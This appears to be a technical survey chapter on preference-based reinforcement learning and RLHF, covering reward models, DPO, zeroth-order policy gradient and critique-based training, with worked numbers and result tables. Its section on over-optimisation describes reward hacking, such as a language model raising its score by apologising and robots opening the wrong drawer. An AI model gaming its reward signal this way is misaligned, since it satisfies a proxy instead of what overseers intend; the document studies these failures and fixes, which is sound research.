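Even 2,000 comparisons are few for training a large network from scratch. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first train a model on unlabelled recordings to predict which states each kind of behaviour will visit. This produces a family of policies, each selected by a vector z of at most a few hundred numbers. Training on the comparisons then only has to find the right z. The loss has the same form as before, but a clip's score is now the similarity between z and the clip's average representation. The system also adjusts the representations to suit the task.

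The main tests used 16 simulated tasks with 2,000 scripted comparisons each. The table shows average returns in the three domains that involve walking or running.

| Domain | Best earlier method | Pretrained representations plus a reward model | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

On Cheetah and Walker, an ordinary reward model added to the representations easily beat the earlier methods, so most of the gain came from the representations. On the Quadruped tasks, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 reduced performance by only about 10%.

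The advantage was less clear with comparisons made by people. On a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, the method scored 70.2 against 76.3 for the best alternative in one version, and 89.0 against 75.1 in the other. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, against 70.0% for the best alternative. The low-quality recordings in the simulated tests may have reduced the earlier methods' performance more than the new method's.

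Other methods ask for fewer answers or collect more information with each one. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that links images to text to answer most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to a more reliable source, which cuts the number of answers needed from that source by up to 80%. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people tag each of 350 choices with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and trained the reward model to predict the tags as well as the choices. When the model's predictions were added to the task reward, a simulated vehicle's success rate was 77.5%, compared with 67.5% without them, but the difference could be due to chance.

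### The same loop in language models

Developers of language models use this loop to make answers more helpful. A model first learns from example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual version, which also penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were under the starting model π₀. The quantity to maximise is, on average,

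r(answer) − β log(π(answer)/π₀(answer))

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 150 times as probable loses about 0.5 from its reward. The average of the logarithm of this probability ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names over-optimisation of the reward model as the main risk of this kind of training.

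### How a policy exploits errors in the reward model

Training searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward. Some of the behaviour it finds is good, and some scores highly only because the reward model is wrong about it. Searching harder finds more of both kinds. It also moves the policy away from the behaviour that people compared, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model that is accurate on the old behaviour may not be accurate on the new behaviour.

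*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a language model could raise its score by apologising. When Christiano's team collected all their Pong labels at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

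*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured overoptimization in language models. A "gold" reward model labelled the comparisons in place of people, and the researchers fitted a second reward model, the proxy, to those labels. As they trained the policy against the proxy, its gold score rose at first and then fell. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the early rise is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the initial gain takes about four times the divergence.

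In both examples, tracking true performance could have revealed the problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind HIL-SERL) reports a case where success rises while the policy also learns something wrong. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and pretrained reward models scored videos of its attempts. The table shows changes in percentage points after training.

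| Source of reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Reward model RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own check | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures had achieved very little. When the failure was neatly opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above chance.

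The penalised objective for language models helps to explain the result. Its solution multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the robot starts with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, and the reward model scores these 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 0.4, the shares become 30%, 25% and 45%. Wrong drawers become much more common, even though the reward model never scores them above successes, because they score higher than the other failures.

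### Fresh comparisons and penalties

Asking for new comparisons as the policy changes lets people give low rankings to outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation decreased with each round of new comparisons and retraining, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

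Penalties need no new labels, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty may have limited how far the policy moved without making it move in a better direction.

A penalty on uncertainty is more selective. Training several reward models shows where they disagree, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining them for this reason. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

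−β log(average of exp(−r/β))

Suppose three reward models score one answer 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and another 1, 2 and 6. Both answers average 3. With β = 1, the cautious reward is 2.99 for the first answer and 1.78 for the second, whose scores vary more. The cautious reward approaches the plain average when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small.

Using several reward models cannot remove errors that all of them share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces exploitation when the reward models have no common bias, but says that in practice they tend to learn the same flawed preferences. Caution can also make results worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited the reward model more when they continued learning from new attempts. When Nabail and colleagues made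 UBP2 avoid uncertain plans during testing, its success rate at opening drawers fell from 77.7% to 30.8%.

A fix aimed at a known flaw can work better. For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues redrew each simulated video with every object not mentioned in the instruction back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. After training on these scores, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. The fix also helped on a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on the original scores and 8.3% before any of this training. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator that can redraw the scene and someone who has identified the kind of mistake to correct.

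## Updating the policy directly from comparisons

A reward model takes extra work to train, and the policy can exploit its errors. Some researchers therefore use comparisons to change θ directly. Direct preference optimisation rewrites the reward-model loss so that the policy takes the reward model's place. Zeroth-order policy gradient makes a small random change to θ, has people compare rollouts from before and after the change, and moves θ towards the version they prefer.

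### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the penalised objective that reward-model training uses for language models, with the starting model π₀ as the reference policy. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. Solving the formula for the reward gives

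r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

L = −Σ log σ(β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)))

Here A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β log(π/π₀) as the predicted reward.

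Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.04. Training starts with π equal to π₀, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the log ratio becomes 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B. With β = 1, the predicted chance rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the same swap raises the predicted chance only to 0.53. To reach 0.80, the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow by a factor of about a million. If both answers have 200 tokens, this requires an average change of only about 3.5% in each token's probability.

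Each update raises the probability of A, the person's choice, and lowers that of B. The update is weighted by β times one minus the predicted probability of that choice, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model can degenerate without this weighting.

The reference policy is usually the model after supervised training, ideally the one that wrote the answers people compared. If that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a substitute on the preferred answers. DPO keeps the effect of the KL penalty because its loss measures every change from the reference.

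The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected answer's drops to a tenth of its earlier value, the loss falls, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, report that the implied rewards do decline during training, depending on the choice of reference policy.

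In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO with a reward model, and did as well or better at summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is much simpler to run because it needs no reward model and no new answers from the policy during training. It does not by itself reduce the number of comparisons needed, because it learns from the same dataset a reward model would.

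### How chance breaks the derivation

The derivation above treats a whole answer as one action with an immediate reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues extend it to problems with many steps. Let V*(s) be the best penalised return available from state s. If an action always leads to the same next state s′, the optimal policy satisfies

β log(π*(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

Summing this over a rollout cancels every V* term except the first, which leaves the return minus V*(s₀). Two rollouts from the same start state share V*(s₀), so it cancels in the comparison, as Z(x) did. Text generation meets the condition because the next state is always the existing text plus the new token.

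If the next state depends on chance, V*(s′) becomes an average over the possible next states. The following step subtracts the value of the state that occurred, so the two terms no longer cancel and leave a difference that depends on chance.

For example, suppose a safe action always earns 2, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model on returns, they prefer the safe rollout to a failed gamble 88% of the time and almost never prefer it to a successful one. They therefore choose the safe rollout in about 0.6 × 0.88, or 53%, of comparisons. DPO would make the safe action more probable, although the gamble earns twice as much on average. A reward model that scores outcomes can learn the values 10, 0 and 2, and a policy trained on those rewards will gamble.

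### Zeroth-order policy gradient

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, designed a method, ZPG, that also works when the environment is random. "Zeroth-order" means that it estimates the policy gradient from differences in value, without computing any slopes. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and create a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
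2. Run N pairs of rollouts, with one rollout from each policy in every pair.
3. Ask M people which rollout in each pair is better. Let p be the share who choose the one from the changed policy.
4. Convert each share into a difference in return. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
5. Average the N differences to get Δ, and update θ ← θ + α(d/μ)Δv, where d is the number of parameters.

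Dividing by μ turns the difference into a slope, and the factor d makes up for looking along only one of d directions.

Suppose 62 of 100 people prefer the changed policy's rollout. The log-odds is log(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, with a standard error of 1/√(100 × 0.62 × 0.38), or 0.21. The true difference for this pair could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.9. With d = 100, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.0001, the policy moves 0.049 along v. If 38 people had preferred the changed policy, it would have moved the same distance in the opposite direction.

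A unanimous vote would give infinite log-odds, so the method limits p to a range. In the experiments this was 0.001 to 0.999, which caps the estimated difference at 6.9.

Several people have to judge each pair because the conversion is not linear. Suppose the current policy always plays safe in the example above and the changed policy always gambles. The true difference in value is 2 in favour of gambling. With 100 votes on each pair, the average estimate is about 1.5, which has the right sign but is too low because of the limits on p. With one vote on each pair, p is 0 or 1 before the limits apply, so every estimate is 6.9 or −6.9. The average is about −0.4, which would move the policy away from gambling however many pairs people judged.

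The distance μ also has to be large enough for the difference to be detectable above the noise, but small enough for the difference to reflect the slope at the current θ. If a change of 0.1 produces a difference of 0.49, a change of 0.01 produces about 0.05, far below the standard error of 0.21.

### How the number of questions grows

Zhang and Ying bound the expected squared length of the gradient after T steps. A small value means the search has nearly settled, though not necessarily at the best policy. With rollouts of H steps and returns between 0 and H, the bound is proportional to

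Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

| Term | Source of error | To halve the term | To offset twice as many parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hd/T | Too few steps | 2 times the steps | 2 times the steps |
| d²√(log M)/√M | Too few votes per pair | About 4 times the votes | About 16 times the votes |
| Hd√d/√N | Too few pairs per step | 4 times the pairs | 8 times the pairs |

The bound on the number of answers, T × M × N, grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, d. Doubling d multiplies the bound by about 2 × 16 × 8 = 256, and halving the error multiplies it by about 32. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real tasks may need far fewer answers. The proof assumes that the value changes smoothly with θ and that the learner knows how differences in return translate into votes.

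A modest ZPG run of 100 steps, with ten pairs of rollouts per step and 100 votes per pair, needs only 2,000 rollouts but 100,000 human answers, which take 111 hours at four seconds each. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues used 700 answers for each simulated robot task. ZPG needs so many because it uses each answer for a single update and then discards it, whereas a reward model learns from all the answers so far.

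### A billion simulated votes

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a grid of 25 squares, about half of which held a random reward or penalty. The policy started in the centre and made 20 moves, each of which went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. It had 100 parameters, one for each move in each square. ZPG ran for 1,000 steps, with 1,000 pairs of rollouts per step and 1,000 simulated people judging each pair, for a total of a billion votes.

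Some tests drew votes from a Weibull model instead of a Bradley-Terry model. In the Weibull model, the order of the two rollouts affects the vote. The table shows the average returns of the final policies.

| Method | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 people | Weibull, 1,000 people | Weibull, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG, changing 20 parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
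| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |
| DPO, updating the reference policy | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

ZPG's lead over the reward model is small. The reported confidence intervals (about ±0.09) come from testing each finished policy 100,000 times and do not seem to include variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since the second version of ZPG scored higher with 100 people than with 1,000. The reward model also learned only from rollouts of an untrained policy, and the PPO training that used it included a KL penalty that ZPG did not have.

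Zhang and Ying attribute DPO's failure to the random moves, which invalidate its loss, and to a poor reference policy. The reference policy seems to have mattered far more, because updating it raised the return from −4.13 to 1.71 (last row of the table) even though the loss was still invalid.

Zhang and Ying also tried splitting the parameters into blocks and having separate groups of people judge changes to each block at the same time. This sped up learning, but each group was smaller, so the estimates were more biased and the final policy was worse. They acknowledge that their methods may require too many questions to be practical, and suggest using AI feedback or reusing information from earlier answers in later updates.

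### Unknown preference models and wrong answers

The log-odds conversion is correct only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) drops this assumption by using only the majority vote. However large the majority, θ moves by a fixed multiple of v if most votes favour the changed policy, and the opposite way otherwise. The proof requires only that people are more likely to prefer the higher return, that this probability rises smoothly with the gap in returns, and that swapping the options reverses the probabilities.

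This creates a problem when outcomes are random. In the gambling example, the safe policy wins 53% of comparisons, so the majority vote moves the policy the wrong way. To address this, the theory has people compare batches of rollouts by their average return. With ten rollouts in each batch, the gamble's average falls below the safe return of 2 only about 5% of the time. But as Zhang and Ying point out, people may not be able to average ten rollouts in their heads. With small batches, the guarantee includes an error that remains when policies are too close for the votes to identify the better one.

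The experiments used one pair of rollouts and one vote per update on two simulated robots, a running HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper. All methods started from the same policy, trained by imitating expert data. In the "linear" tests, the probability of preferring a rollout rose linearly with the return gap, but every method except Sign-SZPO and the evolution strategy assumed a logistic curve. The table shows average final returns over 50 runs.

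| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy (keeps the preferred policy) | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| DPO, updating the reference policy | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot when the votes became linear, while ZPG lost 388 on one and 248 on the other. The cause of this difference is unclear. If ZPG also received one vote per pair, as the description suggests, its log-odds could take only two values. Its update would then be nearly the same as Sign-SZPO's apart from the step size, and better tuning might explain the gap.

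Surprisingly, the policy trained with the reward model ended up worse than it started, even though its predicted reward kept rising. Earlier reward models worked well on simulated robots, so the failure may come from using one comparison per update or from a weak implementation. The good results for direct updates are still notable because these policies were neural networks with thousands of parameters, for which the worst-case bound on the number of questions is impractically large. It probably helped that the starting policy was already competent and the environment had almost no randomness.

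Some of the answers people give when comparing behaviors are mistakes. *RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) adapts DPO to robots' diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. It treats the whole sequence of refinements as one action, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of each refinement. This gives the log ratio that DPO requires.

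In Vatsa and colleagues' approach, each answer rules out the policies that would rank the pair the other way, so a single wrong answer can rule out the policy the person wants. Their loss excludes policies less aggressively, so that answers that conflict with the rest have less influence, and it needs no estimate of how often people err. They report strong performance on long manipulation tasks with 30% of the labels corrupted.

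RoDiF learns from comparisons of whole rollouts by assuming that each action in the preferred rollout was probably better than the action at the same moment in the other. This assumption fails when the preferred rollout starts badly and then recovers. The two rollouts also soon reach different states, so the terms that DPO assumes will cancel may not.

Two other papers develop policy updates that don't use a reward model. *SP3O* (2026) learns from comparisons of segments of behaviour, and *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the zeroth-order approach to networks of agents.

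### Comparisons, scores and gradients

When numerical scores are noisy, a search based on comparisons need not be slower than one based on scores, at least in how the error falls with the number of queries, even though a comparison gives less information than two scores. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) prove this in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* for the general problem of finding the lowest point of an unknown function, where the error is the height above that point.

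| What each query returns | Best possible error after T queries |
|---|---|
| A noisy gradient | Proportional to 1/T |
| A noisy score | Proportional to 1/√T |
| A comparison that is less reliable when the options are close | Proportional to 1/√T |
| A comparison that is equally reliable however close the options are | Falls exponentially |

The third row is for normally distributed noise, as in the probit model. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many noisy gradients, but 100 times as many scores or comparisons. Comparisons can scale as well as scores because, when the gap between two options is small compared with the noise, a score is mostly noise. Keeping only the sign of a noisy difference preserves about 64% of the information about such a gap.

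With n parameters and T queries, no method using scores or comparisons can guarantee an error below roughly √(n/T). Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm, which improves one parameter at a time, achieves about √(n³/T), so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the comparisons it needs by at most about eight. The corresponding factor in ZPG's bound is 256, although the two bounds measure error differently.

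The lower figure also depends on much stronger assumptions. The function must be strongly convex, meaning it forms a single bowl curving upwards in every direction, and its slope must not change too abruptly. The return of a neural-network policy rarely has this shape. Each comparison must also favour the better setting more than half the time, a condition that fails in the gambling example.

These results support using a reward model when human answers are expensive. The learner can use the model to compute noisy policy gradients without more human feedback, whereas ZPG needs new human comparisons for every gradient estimate.

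### When preferences are no harder than rewards

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how to run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on comparisons. The method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new rollout, the method checks whether these functions nearly agree on the difference in reward between it and one fixed rollout. If they do, the method returns that difference. If not, people compare the two rollouts repeatedly, and the method converts the share of votes into a difference and drops the reward functions that no longer fit.

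Wang and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons takes the same number of environment samples as learning from the true reward, provided the algorithm tolerates small errors in the reward. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complex the reward function can be and how accurately it must be estimated, but does not increase with the number of training rollouts.

The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the learner is given the curve relating return gaps to votes, and that this curve is never too flat. The Bradley-Terry curve becomes very flat for large gaps. The bound contains a factor of one over the square of the curve's lowest slope, and this factor is about 500 million if returns can differ by 10. Learning from preferences may therefore need no more rollouts than learning from rewards, but still need far too many answers.

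Some problems would be impossible to solve if people always chose the rollout with the higher return. They would give the same answers whether a successful gamble earned 10 or 3, because both are more than the safe 2. But gambling averages 4 in the first case, which makes it the better policy, and only 1.2 in the second, which makes it the worse one. When answers are noisy, the learner can infer the size of the gap from the size of the majority, provided the curve is known. Wang and colleagues prove that if the curve is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even with only two candidates. Sign-SZPO's guarantee is consistent with this result because it allows for an error that only large batches remove.

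People's preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function can represent this, including the one implied by DPO. Wang and colleagues instead propose looking for a policy, possibly a random mixture of policies, that on average wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) shows that one answer per pair of rollouts is enough to approach the best policy in a broad class of smooth problems. The method estimates a reward and assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Progress can be slow, however. At a moderate level of smoothness (a decay parameter of 3), the bound on the average shortfall falls with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

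These guarantees also count the learner's performance during learning. If only the final policy matters, the learner can ask more exploratory questions. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study this case in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*. The learner starts with old comparisons, which may come from an unreliable judge, and then collects new ones. Their method, PSPL, keeps probability distributions over possible rewards and over how the environment behaves. They prove a bound on the expected shortfall of the final policy, the first of its kind for preference learning, and report better results than existing methods in simulations and image generation.

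### Choosing between a reward model and a direct update

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model depends on which model is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the best behaviour, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. It can find the best policy among those available, whereas DPO may fit the comparisons with a worse one. If the policy is flexible enough but the reward model is too simple, DPO still finds the best policy, while reinforcement learning can produce a worse one because it optimises an inaccurate reward. If both are too limited, either approach can do better.

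With limited data, learning a reward model can take far fewer comparisons than DPO when the reward depends on only a few features. If k of d features affect the reward, DPO's error after n comparisons is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use few features can achieve an error of about k log(d)/n. With 1,000 features of which five matter, these rates differ by a factor of about 29, ignoring constants. The advantage disappears if most features matter.

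Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the more complicated two-stage training gives the strongest results for large models. In principle, a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons, and new answers written by the policy add none. The best supported of the explanations they tested was that judging a behaviour is often easier than producing it. For example, it is easier to recognise that a robot has put a cup on a shelf than to work out the movements needed to put it there. A fairly simple reward model can then learn to judge from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that score well under some simple reward model. When judging a behaviour is as hard as producing it, this explanation gives no reason to expect a reward model to do better.

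## Written critiques in the training of language models

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model solving a competition problem, which asked for the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007. The model correctly set one number to 38 and the rest to 1, but added 54,872 and 1,969 incorrectly. A reward of zero would have counted against all 36 steps of its solution, whereas the critic wrote that the approach was right and only the addition was wrong.

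A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. If a model is right 5.8% of the time, each reward carries about 0.32 bits on average. Pointing to one faulty step out of 36 takes about five bits, not counting any explanation of the fault.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critique-GRPO* that written critiques can greatly shorten a search in the worst case. If a solution has ten steps with five options each, a learner that finds out only whether the final answer is right may have to try most of the 9.8 million possible sequences. About 50 tries are enough if a critic always points to the first wrong step, and about ten if it also supplies the right step.

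Critiques are available during training but usually not when the model is in use. People want a good first answer, and learning to revise well does not necessarily teach a model to give one.

### Fine-tuning on revised answers

An early method was to have the model revise its answer using feedback, then fine-tune the model on the revision. This works only if the model can follow the feedback. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a simple test in which models had to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded at more than a negligible rate.

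*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) made learning from written feedback a repeated procedure. The model writes several revisions, the method selects the one that incorporates the most feedback, and fine-tuning trains the model to produce that revision from the original prompt alone. With human-written feedback, this produced better summaries than fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Adding comparisons brought the summaries to human level.

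Fine-tuning of this kind learns only from the revisions it keeps. It can't use a bad revision as an example of what to avoid.

### Training the first answer on the revision

Song and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. In the two-turn version:

1. The model answers a question x with y.
2. A critic writes a critique c. If y is already right, the exchange normally ends here.
3. The model sees the question, its answer and the critique, and writes a revision y′.
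4. The update changes the probability of giving y′ in response to x alone.

The prompt for the revision tells the model not to mention the critique or its earlier attempt, so y′ can stand as a first answer. The goal is to maximise the expected reward of first answers:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

The revisions come from a different distribution, because the model had the critique in front of it. Importance weighting corrects for this:

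∇J(θ) = E[w (R(x, y′) − b) ∇ log π(y′|x)], with w = π(y′|x) / π(y′|x, y, c)

The correction is exact on average, but the weights vary far too much over long answers, as they do over long rollouts. Song and colleagues measured the two probabilities on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They differed by about 14% per token, which compounds to a typical factor of 10⁶² over roughly 1,100 tokens.

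They therefore set w to 1 and accept the bias. The table shows the possible effect of this bias when a question has two right methods and the critique steers the model towards the second. The baseline b is 0.4, the average reward of first answers. The last two columns give the average push on each answer's score.

| Answer | Share of first answers | Share of revisions | Weight w | Push with weights | Push without weights |
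|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, method 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | +0.18 | −0.14 |
| Right, method 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | −0.24 | −0.35 |

Without weights, the update lowers the probability of a good method if it rarely appears in the revisions. Ordinary supervised training on good labels has the same side effect. But the unweighted update still lowers the probability of a wrong answer, and its estimate is far less noisy. In the experiments, versions that kept the weights but limited their size were unstable and did worse.

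### What to compare the revisions with

The usual baseline comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to the same question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. This baseline fails for revisions when the critiques work well. Suppose 95% of revisions are right and the group size is eight, as in the experiments. All eight revisions are right in 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of groups. Every reward in such a group equals the average, so the model learns nothing from it, even if most of the first answers were wrong.

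Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. If two of the eight first answers were correct, b is 0.25 and each correct revision gets a credit of +0.75. The credit is zero only when all the first answers are correct too, and then the model has nothing left to learn from that question.

Another option is to subtract the reward of each revision's own first answer. This is usually noisier, and a pair in which both answers are right contributes nothing to the update.

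The proof that the first-answer baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged relies on the importance weights, which the final method drops. Without them, the baseline also affects how strongly the model imitates its revisions. In the table's example, using the revisions' average of 0.95 as the baseline would cut the push towards method 2 from 0.49 to about 0.05. Some of the new baseline's advantage may therefore come from stronger imitation, as well as from giving a signal to groups that had none.

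The full algorithm adds this term, weighted by 0.1, to ordinary GRPO on both the first answer and the revision. In the mathematics runs, the weight rises gradually from zero.

### Predicting the critique

The second method trains the model to write the critique itself. It adds a supervised loss to the reward for both turns:

maximise E[R(x, y) + R(x, y′)] − λL, with L = −log π(c | x, y, a request for a critique)

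The experiments used λ = 0.2. Training never uses a corrected answer as a target, so it isn't obvious why the model's answers should improve.

One reason critiques can save samples is that they let the model learn from failed answers. On one of the puzzles, the untrained model was right 0.1% of the time, so fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain a right one. GRPO learns nothing from groups with no right answer, but when each failed answer comes with a critique of up to 200 words, every token of the critique contributes to the loss.

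Song and colleagues also argue that rare successes change only some of the features the model uses to represent a problem, and that predicting critiques can change others. Their proof covers early training with a fixed set of answers and assumes the critiques are varied enough. It shows that the features change, but not that the reward increases.

### Puzzles, mathematics and writing

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table gives scores for first answers, without any critique. Puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages, and models scored the writing from 1 to 10. The mathematics rows show results after training on the DeepMath problem set.

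| Test | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, answer and revision | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (distance to nearest zero) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
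| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (varied writing) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are largest on puzzles and stories, where the test closely resembled the training data. On AIME, which has 30 problems, the differences are too small to mean much. Another baseline, Feedback Descent, uses critiques to rewrite the prompt without changing the model's parameters. It scored 8.25 on stories but barely improved the puzzle results.

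Ordinary training on both turns mostly did not improve first answers over training on one turn. On Knights and Knaves, the model learned to use critiques, raising the accuracy of its revisions to 63.6%, but its first answers, written without critiques, stayed at 35.2%. With critique prediction, revisions reached 91.0% and first answers 88.0%. On Binary Matrix, however, two-turn GRPO alone brought first answers to 95%, a large exception that Song and colleagues do not explain.

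Other tests used Knights and Knaves and MATH500. Comparing revisions with first answers worked better than comparing them with each other, and imitating the correct revisions worked worst. Replacing the critique with a statement of whether the answer was correct also reduced the gains, so the critique's content mattered.

A model trained to predict critiques can criticise its own answers at inference time. Over up to five rounds of self-criticism, such a model improved in accuracy more than one rewarded for useful self-criticism, although the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

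### How much comes from a stronger critic

A critic with 235 billion parameters can often solve the problem itself. In a shortest-path example, the learner had answered that the maze was impossible, and the critic listed every square on the way to the goal. In the sum-of-cubes example, the critique included the right total. So the learner may be learning from a stronger model's solutions as well as its criticism. The study did not compare this method with fine-tuning on solutions written by the critic, which would have been a natural baseline.

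*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a safeguard for critics with access to the reference answer. In one variant, the critic deletes any comment that contains the answer unless the student's solution already contains it.

Replacing the critic with people would also be hard. Each training step used 256 first answers, so the roughly 616 steps of the shortest-path run could have required almost 158,000 critiques. At one minute each, these would take about 2,600 hours to write.

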